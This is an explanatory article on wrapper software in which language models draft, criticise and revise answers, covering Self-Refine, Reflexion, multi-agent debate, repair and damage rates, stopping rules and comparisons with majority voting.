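# Wrapper software that has language models propose, criticise and revise: how it works and whether it makes outputs more reliable

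## What a proposer and critic wrapper is, and how to tell whether it helps

A proposer and critic wrapper is ordinary software that calls a language model several times on the same task and gives each call a different job. One call writes a draft, another looks for faults in it, and a third rewrites it to fix them. The wrapper writes the prompts, passes text from one call to the next and decides when to stop. Engineers also call it an orchestration layer, a scaffold or a harness. People build these wrappers because a second look sometimes corrects a model's mistakes and costs less when software does it than when a person does.

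Each model call has a role, or job, which the wrapper sets through the prompt, context and tools it supplies. The proposer (also called the "generator" or "author" in papers) produces the draft. The critic (or "evaluator", "reviewer" or "verifier") looks for faults in it. The reviser changes the draft in response, and is often the proposer with a new prompt. Some wrappers add a judge, which chooses between answers or decides whether one is good enough to accept.

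### Calls, and the loop around them

A model call is one exchange in which a language model takes in text and returns text. Providers meter calls in tokens, which are fragments of words. The model keeps nothing from the call afterwards. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who use its Claude models, calls the interface stateless because the caller sends the whole conversation again with every request. In the guide's example, a greeting takes 12 input tokens and the follow-up question takes 30, because the second request also includes the greeting and the reply. A newer option, still in beta, lets the service store the conversation between requests, but the stored copy expires five minutes after the last request.

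A critic works from what the wrapper puts in its prompt and what the model learned in training. The wrapper also controls where the draft appears to come from. Anthropic notes that earlier replies in a conversation need not have come from Claude, so a wrapper can present a model's own draft as someone else's work, or someone else's draft as the model's own.

The basic loop is short:

```
draft = call(PROPOSER_PROMPT, task)
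for round in 1 .. MAX_ROUNDS:
    critique = call(CRITIC_PROMPT, task, draft)
    if good_enough(critique):              # stop rule
        break
    draft = call(REVISER_PROMPT, task, draft, critique)
return draft
```

The brackets after each `call` list everything the model receives. The stop rule might look for a word such as PASS, compare a score with a threshold or check a test report. Here the rule runs before the reviser, so the reviser cannot spoil an approved draft.

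Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a published code example, has nearly this shape. Its prompt tells the critic to assess a program's correctness, running time and style without solving the task itself, and to return a verdict of PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL with reasons. Only PASS ends the loop. There is no limit on rounds, so if the critic never approved, the loop would keep running and costing money indefinitely. The sample task asks for a stack, a simple data structure, whose operations all run in constant time. The first draft achieves this, and the critic calls the core algorithm correct and efficient, but it still returns NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT and requests error handling, documentation and input checks. The second draft adds all of these, but it also restricts the stack to whole numbers, which the task never mentioned.

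### What the designer has to choose

The critic can run on the same model as the proposer or on a different one. Using the same model is simpler to set up, but it tends to miss the kinds of mistakes it is inclined to make itself (correlated errors). The critic can also start from a fresh context or share the proposer's. In the stack example, it receives the finished code without the "thoughts" that the proposer wrote beforehand. Sharing those thoughts would give the critic more to inspect, but would also expose it to the reasoning that led to any mistake.

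Critic prompts also differ in the form of criticism they request. One printed in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) calls for free-form feedback that is actionable and specific and "suggests a clear improvement", which implies that the draft needs one. The more guarded prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) instructs the model to assume neither that the answer is right nor that it is wrong, to flag an error only when it can name a specific one, to offer no new answer, and to write "No errors found" if it finds none. Criteria scored PASS or FAIL have a practical advantage over both kinds of comment, because software can act on the scores directly.

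This kind of wording changes results. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested five revision instructions on the same first answers from 11 models, using BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. All five instructions lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and pushing models more forcefully to switch answers added more errors than it corrected.

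A critic may have tools that let it run the program, search the web or open a source that the draft cites. Tools are the usual way to give the critic outside information, meaning information that the draft was not based on.

The last choice is which draft to return. The pseudocode returns the latest one, on the assumption that revision never makes a draft worse. *CyberCorrect* (2026) found that 22.7% of corrections made the output worse with naive retrying, and borrowed remedies from control engineering, including rolling back to an earlier draft. But a wrapper that returns the best draft needs a way to rank drafts, and unless a test suite or similar measure is available, that takes another model call, which may rank them wrongly.

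These choices combine into a few common arrangements. In self-criticism, one model drafts, criticises and revises, as in Self-Refine, a method from 2023. With a separate critic, a second call to the same model or a call to a different one looks for faults, using its own prompt. In multi-agent debate, several peer agents answer, read one another's answers and answer again. In an adversarial pair, two agents get opposing instructions, for instance one to defend an answer and the other to attack it, and a judge decides between them. The largest wrappers have many roles, which may include planning, searching, ranking and merging as well as criticism.

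### Repair and damage

Whatever the arrangement, a round of criticism and revision can do two things to a draft that matter for accuracy: make a wrong one right or make a right one wrong. Let *a* be the share of first drafts that are right. Let the repair rate *r* be the share of wrong drafts that come right, and the damage rate *h* the share of right drafts that go wrong. Of the right drafts, a(1 − h) survive. Of the wrong ones, which make up 1 − a of the total, (1 − a)r join them. Accuracy after the round is therefore

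a' = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r

and the change is (1 − a)r − ah. The round helps only if r/h is greater than a/(1 − a).

With invented rates of h = 0.05 and r = 0.30, the loop spoils 5% of right drafts and repairs 30% of wrong ones, a share six times as large. If half the first drafts are right, accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.475 + 0.15 = 0.625. If 90% are right, it falls from 0.90 to 0.855 + 0.03 = 0.885. The critic and reviser perform identically in both cases, but in the second, right drafts outnumber wrong ones nine to one, which outweighs the sixfold difference in rates.

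The split into keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones goes back at least to *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) shows that to raise accuracy, a loop's repair rate must be more than 3 times its damage rate when starting accuracy is 0.75, and more than 19 times when it is 0.95. At 0.95, a loop that damages more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error.

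Zhang counted repairs and damage for a range of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that reconsidered their answers without outside information. Four of the cases appear below. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems. The two ratios are calculated from Zhang's counts.

| Model and task | Right at first | Repair rate | Damage rate | r/h | a/(1 − a) | Change, points |
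|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 14.6 | 6.1 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, but still gained 25 points because it had so few right answers to lose. Across the whole panel, always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. A loop that helped last year's model may well hurt this year's on the same task, just because first drafts have improved.

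As *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) sets out, a wrapper that revises only what the critic flags corrects a wrong claim if the critic flags it and the reviser then fixes it, so the repair rate is the product of those two chances. The damage rate is likewise the chance of a false alarm times the chance that the rewrite makes a correct claim wrong. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that detection and correction rates can differ widely. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected 26.8%. A Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, presumably because it revised its answers whether or not it had noticed an error. DeepSeek, the most accurate model in the test at 94%, corrected the smallest share, 16.7%. That figure is probably rough because such an accurate model makes few errors to count, but it makes sense that the remaining errors would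 be the hard ones. At 94% accuracy, a repair rate of 16.7% improves accuracy only if the damage rate stays below about 1.1%.

A wrapper can limit the harm from revision by leaving some drafts unchanged. Zhang trained a gate that predicts from the first answer whether revision is worth attempting. With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it to 86.0%. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal inference, the gate also blocked the useful revisions, so accuracy stayed at 56.1%, whereas revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory.

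If the two rates stay constant, the same formula gives the accuracy after each further round. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy then approaches r/(r + h), wherever it started. With the invented rates above, the limit is 0.30/0.35, or about 0.857. Accuracy rises towards this limit if it starts at 0.50 and falls towards it if it starts at 0.90, with each round closing 35% of the remaining gap. The paper's curves fitted well over five rounds of simply asking the question again, but rates need not stay constant. In *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), where models repeatedly repaired scripts that configure computing infrastructure, the share of checks passed reached 83.1% at the third round, peaked at 83.4% at the fourth and then slipped to 82.6%. The slip is small, and the rounds after the third added almost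 nothing, but with constant rates the share would have levelled off without falling.

Accuracy before and after a loop does not reveal how often the loop repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Reitich takes a published result in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reconsidering. That loss of eight could mean anything from no repairs and 8 spoiled answers to 9 repairs and 17 spoiled ones. A designer can tell these cases apart only by logging the result for each item before and after the loop. A loop that repairs nothing needs a better critic, while one that repairs wrong answers but spoils more right ones needs a better stop rule.

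### The fair rival

Even when a loop clearly beats a single call, the gain may come only from making more calls, so the loop should also be compared with a simpler method that makes the same number. Three rounds of criticism and revision take seven calls, and extra calls raise accuracy even without criticism. The simplest way to use them is a majority vote (also known as self-consistency), which means asking the same question several times, with enough randomness that the answers vary, and keeping the most common one. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), a small model (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters) got 70.1% of GSM8K problems right with one sample and 80.9% with a vote over sixteen.

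A wrapper should therefore be compared with a vote on an equal budget, meaning that both are allowed the same number of calls or tokens. Mirzaei ran 36 such comparisons, giving the vote as many tokens as the method was measured to use, including those for critiques. No method was reliably better than the vote. In ten comparisons the method was reliably worse, and all ten involved methods in which the model inspects its own output. The models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the questions were all mathematics, and with 150 questions per benchmark the design could miss a difference of less than about five points. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate beat a single call by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks but had no advantage over a vote over nine samples.

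The vote does not always score highest. *PACE* (2026) collects such comparisons, including one with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in which debate scored 1.3 points above the vote at comparable compute. In the same comparison, mixture-of-agents, which uses a further call to merge several answers into one, scored 2.7 points above the vote.

A single call with a larger output allowance is another reasonable baseline, but findings on how it compares with debate conflict. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) gave one model ten times the usual output allowance and prompted it to try several approaches and verify. In one case, it scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that debate still beat a single model with a larger allowance, though the vote did at least as well as debate.

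"Equal" depends on what one counts. Mirzaei counted only the tokens that the models wrote, which favours wrappers, because a critic also has to read the draft and the provider charges for that. Wrappers can also take longer, because votes can run in parallel, while a critic has to wait for the draft and a reviser has to wait for the critic.

Voting only works when software can tally the answers, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two good essays or two working programs will rarely match word for word, so most of what commercial wrappers produce needs a different equal-budget baseline, either several drafts with a way to pick one, or one long call. Voting also returns whichever answer the model produces most often, so if that answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return it.

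### Is checking easier than producing?

The usual argument for a critic is that a model can recognise a good answer more easily than it can write one. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Nobody can in practice recover the primes from the product, but anyone with a computer can quickly confirm the right pair. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this mathematical version of the argument to P versus NP, the question in computer science of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. It also describes a second version, from psychology, based on the finding that people often recognise a name on a list that they could not have recalled unprompted.

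Neither version covers every task. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is largely enthusiastic about the idea, but it acknowledges that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. The number of acceptable answers also matters. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that a proposer needs to find only one good answer and can pick an easy one, whereas a checker has to judge any answer it is given, including borderline ones.

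A critic's objections are more useful than its approval because they are easier to check. If the objection is that line 40 of a program fails on an empty list, anyone can run the program on an empty list and see. Approving the program means claiming that it works on every possible input, which no single test can confirm. Yet most stop rules end the revision loop when the critic approves.

Mirzaei tests the argument directly on small models. Each model generated eight answers to a question and chose the best, and Mirzaei compared that choice with the most common of the eight. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, taking the most common answer scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on the two benchmarks; the model picked the first answer on the list about three-quarters of the time. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap shrank to 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Larger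 models seem better at recognising good answers, but in these tests the larger model only matched the results of taking the most common answer.

Outside information makes checking easier without improving the draft. With an answer key or a thorough set of tests, checking becomes almost mechanical. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, the critic could consult reference values, and these proved necessary for repair. When a detector flagged an error without supplying the correct value, the model had to try again from memory, and its chance of success was near zero for an obscure compound it had never learned.

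The information has to be right, though. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a programming problem where the first solution passed both the public and the hidden tests but failed a test that a model had generated from unreliable reference code. A wrapper that relied on such a test would start repairing a working program. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when unaided and 100 when it also had material from a second model, Mistral. In a separate experiment on 500 arithmetic problems, Llama's worked solutions raised Mistral's accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%, but Mistral's worked solutions lowered Llama's accuracy from 83.8% to 67.4%.

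## One model criticising its own draft: Self-Refine and Reflexion

In the simplest proposer and critic wrapper, one model fills every role. Self-Refine and Reflexion, both from March 2023, introduced methods of this kind that much of the later research on self-criticism tests or disputes. Their scores are now mostly of historical interest because they ran on GPT-4 and earlier models, which have long been superseded, but newer wrappers follow the same pattern in their loops.

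### Self-Refine

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) gave one model three prompts, one each for drafting, criticising and revising. Each prompt includes a few worked examples. Those in the criticising prompt show the model how to point to a particular part of the draft and propose a change. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the feedback is that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better.

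The reviser receives every earlier draft and comment in sequence, so it can avoid repeating a mistake. The critic receives only the task and the latest draft. The loop ends after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score. The wrapper then returns the last draft.

The experiments covered seven tasks. These are the results for GPT-4:

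| Task | First draft | After the loop | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8 | 36.2 | Preference |
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 | Preference |
| Inventing an acronym | 30.4 | 56.0 | Preference |
| Making code more readable | 27.4 | 56.2 | Preference, and GPT-4's rating of variable names |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 | Share of programs optimised |
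| Writing text that uses 20 to 30 given words | 15.0 | 45.0 | Coverage of the words |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.9 | 93.1 | Share solved |

To produce the preference scores, people compared a subset of the outputs without knowing which version was which, and GPT-4 served as a stand-in judge. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 68% for acronyms to 82% for sentiment. The revised dialogue replies were preferred in about three out of four comparisons, but the scores don't measure how much better they were.

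The loop barely changed the mathematics scores. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of answers. Only 74.8% of its first answers were right, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. GPT-3.5 gained nothing, although it started at only 64.1%. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

Specific feedback mattered much more on some tasks than on others. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it revised without any. On making code faster, the three scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failed cases from the code and mathematics tasks. The feedback misplaced the error in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%, while the reviser mishandled good feedback in only 6%.

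Self-Refine also tested whether the extra calls alone explained the gains, by having people compare the refined output with four separate drafts from ChatGPT. People preferred the refined output to all four. This is a reasonable test for tasks where no vote is possible, though three rounds of refinement use more calls than four separate drafts.

### Reflexion

In *Reflexion* (2023), Shinn, Berman and colleagues had the model attempt a task, write a note on what went wrong and start again with the note in its prompt. An evaluator marks each attempt as a success or failure, or gives it a score. The model, acting as critic, then reads the record of the attempt, the result and any earlier notes, and writes a new one. The wrapper keeps the latest one to three notes. The model's parameters never change, so anything it learns from one attempt to the next is in those notes.

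In one example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug but went to the wrong desk to use the lamp, and failed. In its note, the agent recorded that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first. It succeeded on the second attempt.

The evaluator used a different source of information in each set of experiments. In ALFWorld, the environment reported when a task was complete. A simple rule also triggered a reflection and a restart if the agent took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action that produced the same response. With that rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials, while an agent that restarted without notes stopped improving after the sixth or seventh trial. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the wrapper compared each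 answer with the correct one. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests, and the wrapper ran them.

The programming results depended on how good those tests were. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, it fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. The loop accepted programs that passed the model's own tests, but 1.4% of these were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. Of the MBPP programs that failed the model's tests, 59% were correct.

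Shinn and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed, using 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% with a single attempt and 68% with the full method. Without tests it solved 52%, because it could not detect when a program already worked and kept editing it. With tests but no written reflection, it solved 60%, the same as with a single attempt. Each eight-point gap is only four problems, so these figures are suggestive at best, but the loss without tests fits later findings.

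The notes did not help on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the agent showed no sign of improvement after four trials. This seems to be because success there required varied searches, and the agent kept trying similar ones.

### What happened without the answer key

On HotpotQA, Reflexion used the correct answer between attempts, which a wrapper would not have in real use. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much this had contributed to earlier gains. They repeated the experiments of Reflexion and another method, RCI, first using the correct answer to decide when to stop, then making the model decide for itself whether to keep its answer. Each round used one call to review the answer and another to answer again. One of the tests was CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

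| Model and test | First answer | Stopped by the correct answer | Without it, round 1 | Without it, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
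| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

With the answer key, the wrapper never revises a right answer, so the damage rate is zero and accuracy can only rise or stay the same. On a multiple-choice test, even random guessing would raise the score if the loop stopped at the first right guess. Without the key, the model also reconsiders its right answers. GPT-3.5's fall on CommonSenseQA means that it changed at least half of its right answers to wrong ones in the first round. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options, which often look somewhat relevant, so a prompt to find problems pushes the model towards one of them.

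In the GSM8K result that Reitich analysed, GPT-4's count of right answers fell from 191 to 183 after one round and to 178 after a second. Self-criticism has little room to help on tasks that a model already does well. GPT-4 started with only nine wrong answers, so spoiling ten right ones would have outweighed fixing all nine.

A weak model can still lose more accuracy than a strong one if its damage rate is high enough. Llama-2, with 70 billion parameters, started at 62.0% on GSM8K and fell to 43.5% and then 36.5%. At that starting point, its repair rate needed to be only about 1.6 times its damage rate to avoid losing accuracy, whereas GPT-4's had to be 21 times.

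The review prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GSM8K told the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. As in Zhang's tests, neutral wording also lowered accuracy. With a prompt stating that the answer might be right or wrong, GPT-4-Turbo went from 91.5% on GSM8K to 88.0% and then 90.0%. With a prompt to verify the answer and explain, it scored 91.0%, a drop of one question in 200 from its original score. Self-Refine's mathematics scores probably stayed flat for a similar reason, since a critic that approves nearly every answer causes few changes, good or bad.

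A second problem was that some loops started from poor first prompts. One Self-Refine task was to write text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the words. The original experiment had reached 67.0% after the whole loop, which took six extra calls. Running the loop on the better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

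The third problem was that methods were compared using different numbers of responses. Huang and colleagues repeated a debate experiment on GSM8K with three copies of GPT-3.5. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Debate reached 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine, while a majority vote reached 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine. The original study had compared debate with a vote over only three answers, which scored 82.5% in the replication, so debate had looked slightly better.

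### Where self-correction works

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, looked for the same faults across research published up to May 2024. Their main requirement was that the first answer be the best the model could produce with the information available to the loop. Self-Refine failed this test on more than one task. Some of its first prompts contained examples with wrong labels, while its revision prompts had correct ones. Another method, RARR, searched the web to correct a draft but not to write it, although the proposer could have used the same search.

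Excluding such cases, they found no major study in which a model reliably corrected its own answers through prompting alone on general tasks. They attributed the difficulty to the feedback, as Madaan and colleagues had for their failed cases. Models could usually revise well when the feedback was reliable.

The exceptions were tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If someone asks for politicians born in New York, the model can check each name in its answer separately, which is simpler than recalling the whole list. Another exception was Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, because anyone can work out whether the result is 24.

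Self-correction also worked with reliable outside information, such as the results of running a program. Kamoi and colleagues regard that as a fair comparison because those results can't easily be used before the program exists. Training models to give feedback also helped, usually with more than 100,000 examples. It was still unclear whether any of these loops beat voting among several samples or ranking them, since many studies had not compared them.

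### Reasoning models and their own mistakes

Kamoi and colleagues' survey predates reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models often correct earlier steps as they work, so they might be expected to criticise their own drafts better.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, a user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the wrong answer appears at the start of the model's own reply, and the model has to continue from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

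1 − (share corrected in the model's own text) / (share corrected in the user's text)

so that 0 means the position makes no difference and 1 means the model never corrects the error in its own text. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

The blind spot was small and sometimes negative for reasoning models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning corrected 91.6% of errors planted in its own solutions to GSM8K problems, and 88.9% of the same errors when they appeared in the user's message. An 8-billion-parameter version improved less evenly. Its blind spot on GSM8K fell from 97% to 13% with the extra training, but on trivial questions it was still 49%.

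Tsui traces the difference to training data. Words such as "wait" and "but", which often introduce a correction, are rare in the examples used to train ordinary chat models and common in those used to train reasoning models. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot of the ordinary models by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-32B's accuracy in non-reasoning mode rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, not far below the 89.4% it reached in reasoning mode.

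These results suggest that a wrapper should pass a draft to the critic as someone else's text, but the benefit may be modest. Most of the errors in the benchmark were planted, including some that the model would never make itself. When Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and moved them to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The test also told the models only to continue writing, not to check for errors. A critic's prompt asks for faults, which makes them easier to find.

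Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so it measures only repair, not how often a reasoning model would abandon a right answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model in Zhang's counts, rarely abandoned right answers on GSM8K. Given how often it fixed wrong answers and abandoned right ones there, revision would stop raising accuracy once about 92% of first answers were right.

### When to stop revising

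Most of the improvement tends to come early. In Self-Refine's experiments, the average score for making code faster rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, then to 27.9 and 28.8 in the next two. In *GIER* (2025), a later method that also has a model criticise its own output, most of the gains over five rounds came in the first three. When checking scientific claims, the model found more of the relevant evidence in each of those three rounds, then levelled off and slipped back slightly. Its verdicts did not become more accurate. The *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) also stopped improving after about three rounds, though each further round added time.

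A limit of three rounds is therefore a sensible default, but it treats a good first draft the same as a bad one. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) measured three models and found that gains shrank with each round while the cost rose roughly linearly. Under those conditions, the best policy is to use the same threshold in every round to decide when to stop, and in the experiments this consistently beat a fixed number of rounds.

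Drafts that are already correct most need a stop rule. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) tested programs written by small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In one setup, a Qwen model wrote the program, the wrapper ran it and a Llama model revised it. When the wrapper forced every program through three rounds, the newly broken programs outnumbered the newly fixed ones by 6, 7 and 22. With early stopping, which kept the same reviser away from code that already worked, the total number of solved problems rose with each round.

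A wrapper without tests might ask the model whether its work is finished, but the answer can be unreliable. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026), models drew a box around an object in a picture and then judged whether the box was right. Most boxes were correct, yet the models' average confidence in them was about 40%, and it correlated only weakly with how well the box fitted (about 0.23, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A wrapper could instead stop when the model makes no more changes, but then it could run indefinitely. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) had GPT-4o repeatedly improve its own instructions. Their length settled at 200 to 300 words, but about 30% of the distinct words were new in each version, even when nothing had gone wrong.

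*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) proposes a rule for using a checker that makes mistakes when a model writes and repairs plans. The rule separately tracks how often the checker accepts bad plans and how often it rejects good ones. It uses these rates to calculate Youden's J, the chance that the checker accepts a good plan minus the chance that it accepts a bad one. If J is zero, acceptance carries no information about the plan, and if J is negative, the checker accepts bad plans more often than good ones. If the wrapper cannot establish whether J is positive or negative, it stops using the checker's verdict to end the loop and keeps the best version so far.

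*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) followed up to five revisions of the same answers and found that a model revising its own work gained almost nothing after the first revision. Giving it an answer from a different model sometimes produced a larger first improvement, but later rounds did not sustain it, even though the two models made different errors on about 30% of the questions. The paper recommends using the extra computation for independent samples or an outside check instead of further revisions.

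## Several models comparing answers: multi-agent debate

Multi-agent debate replaces the single critic with a group of model calls, known as agents, that revise their answers after reading one another's. Each agent proposes, criticises and revises, and none has to defend a side. Unlike in self-criticism, each agent can compare its answer with other attempts.

### The original procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, described the version that most later studies test:

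```
answers = [call(question) for each agent]
for round in 1 .. ROUNDS:
    answers = [call(question, own answer, others' answers) for each agent]
return most_common(answers)
```

All the agents update at the same time, using the answers from the previous round. In the original experiments they nearly always agreed by the end, and later versions settle any remaining disagreement with a vote. Without the update rounds, the procedure is a plain majority vote, so comparing the two shows whether exchanging answers helps.

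In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent reaches a total of 225 gems by guessing. The other works out that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, which gives the correct total of 595. After reading both solutions, the first agent adopts the right number of rubies but keeps part of its mistake about the emeralds, and gets 560. It reaches 595 in the next round.

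The experiments used GPT-3.5, mostly with three agents and two rounds. These are the main results, in per cent. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects.

| Task | One answer | Self-criticism | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
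| Legal chess moves | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

Debate came first on every task, but the evidence that it beats a vote is weak. On GSM8K it led by four questions out of 100, which is within the margin of error. The vote also counted only three answers, and it did better than debate when Huang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of responses. Du and colleagues left the vote out of the last three rows because those answers are hard to compare, although MMLU's multiple-choice answers would have been easy to count.

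Unlike a vote, debate can still return an answer that no agent gave at first. In another example, ChatGPT and Bard, an early Google model, work out how long a download takes when a forced restart erases its progress at 40%. They first answer 120 and 100 minutes. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT includes the whole second download and gets the correct answer of 160 minutes. On a set of 20 problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two solved 17 by debating.

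Du and colleagues also noticed that the agents tended to agree with one another. Prompts that made them slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers. Sometimes all the agents settled on the same wrong answer and confidently affirmed it.

### Debate against a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of using several agents from the effect of having them debate. They ran five agents on seven benchmarks and compared several forms of debate with a vote on the agents' first answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single answer, 73.8% for the best form of debate and 76.9% for the vote. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

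With Qwen, almost all of the vote's average lead came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99%, a single agent 81%, and the debate variant with the best average 76%. The vote and debate tied at about 73% on the other six benchmarks. With Llama, the vote was ahead on six of the seven. Even where the two tied, the vote was the better choice because it needed five calls, while two rounds of debate among five agents needed fifteen. When all the Qwen agents read one another's answers, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds of debate to 70.5% after five.

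The variant in which one central agent merged all the agents' answers did worst. On arithmetic with Qwen, it scored 43% after two rounds, about half the score of a single agent. Merging leaves the final answer to one model call, which can make a new mistake.

The largest of these comparisons is *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, which covers more than 5,500 runs and 23 open-weight models, ranging from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. It compared debates, in which three agents answered over three rounds (nine responses in all), with a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Its last column is for debates in which each agent also had a persona, such as an unusual character or style of thinking.

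| Task | One answer | Vote over nine | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.9 |

Debate and the vote showed no clear difference on the first three tasks, but the vote was reliably better on CommonSenseQA. Agents in the study also wrote biographies of computer scientists. A panel of other models judged 54.6% of the checkable claims accurate in single drafts, 55.6% after debate and 64.6% when the study pooled nine independent drafts. The last figure is probably better evidence about pooling than about debate, since each of the nine was just another single draft. Even so, reading other agents' biographies improved accuracy by only one percentage point.

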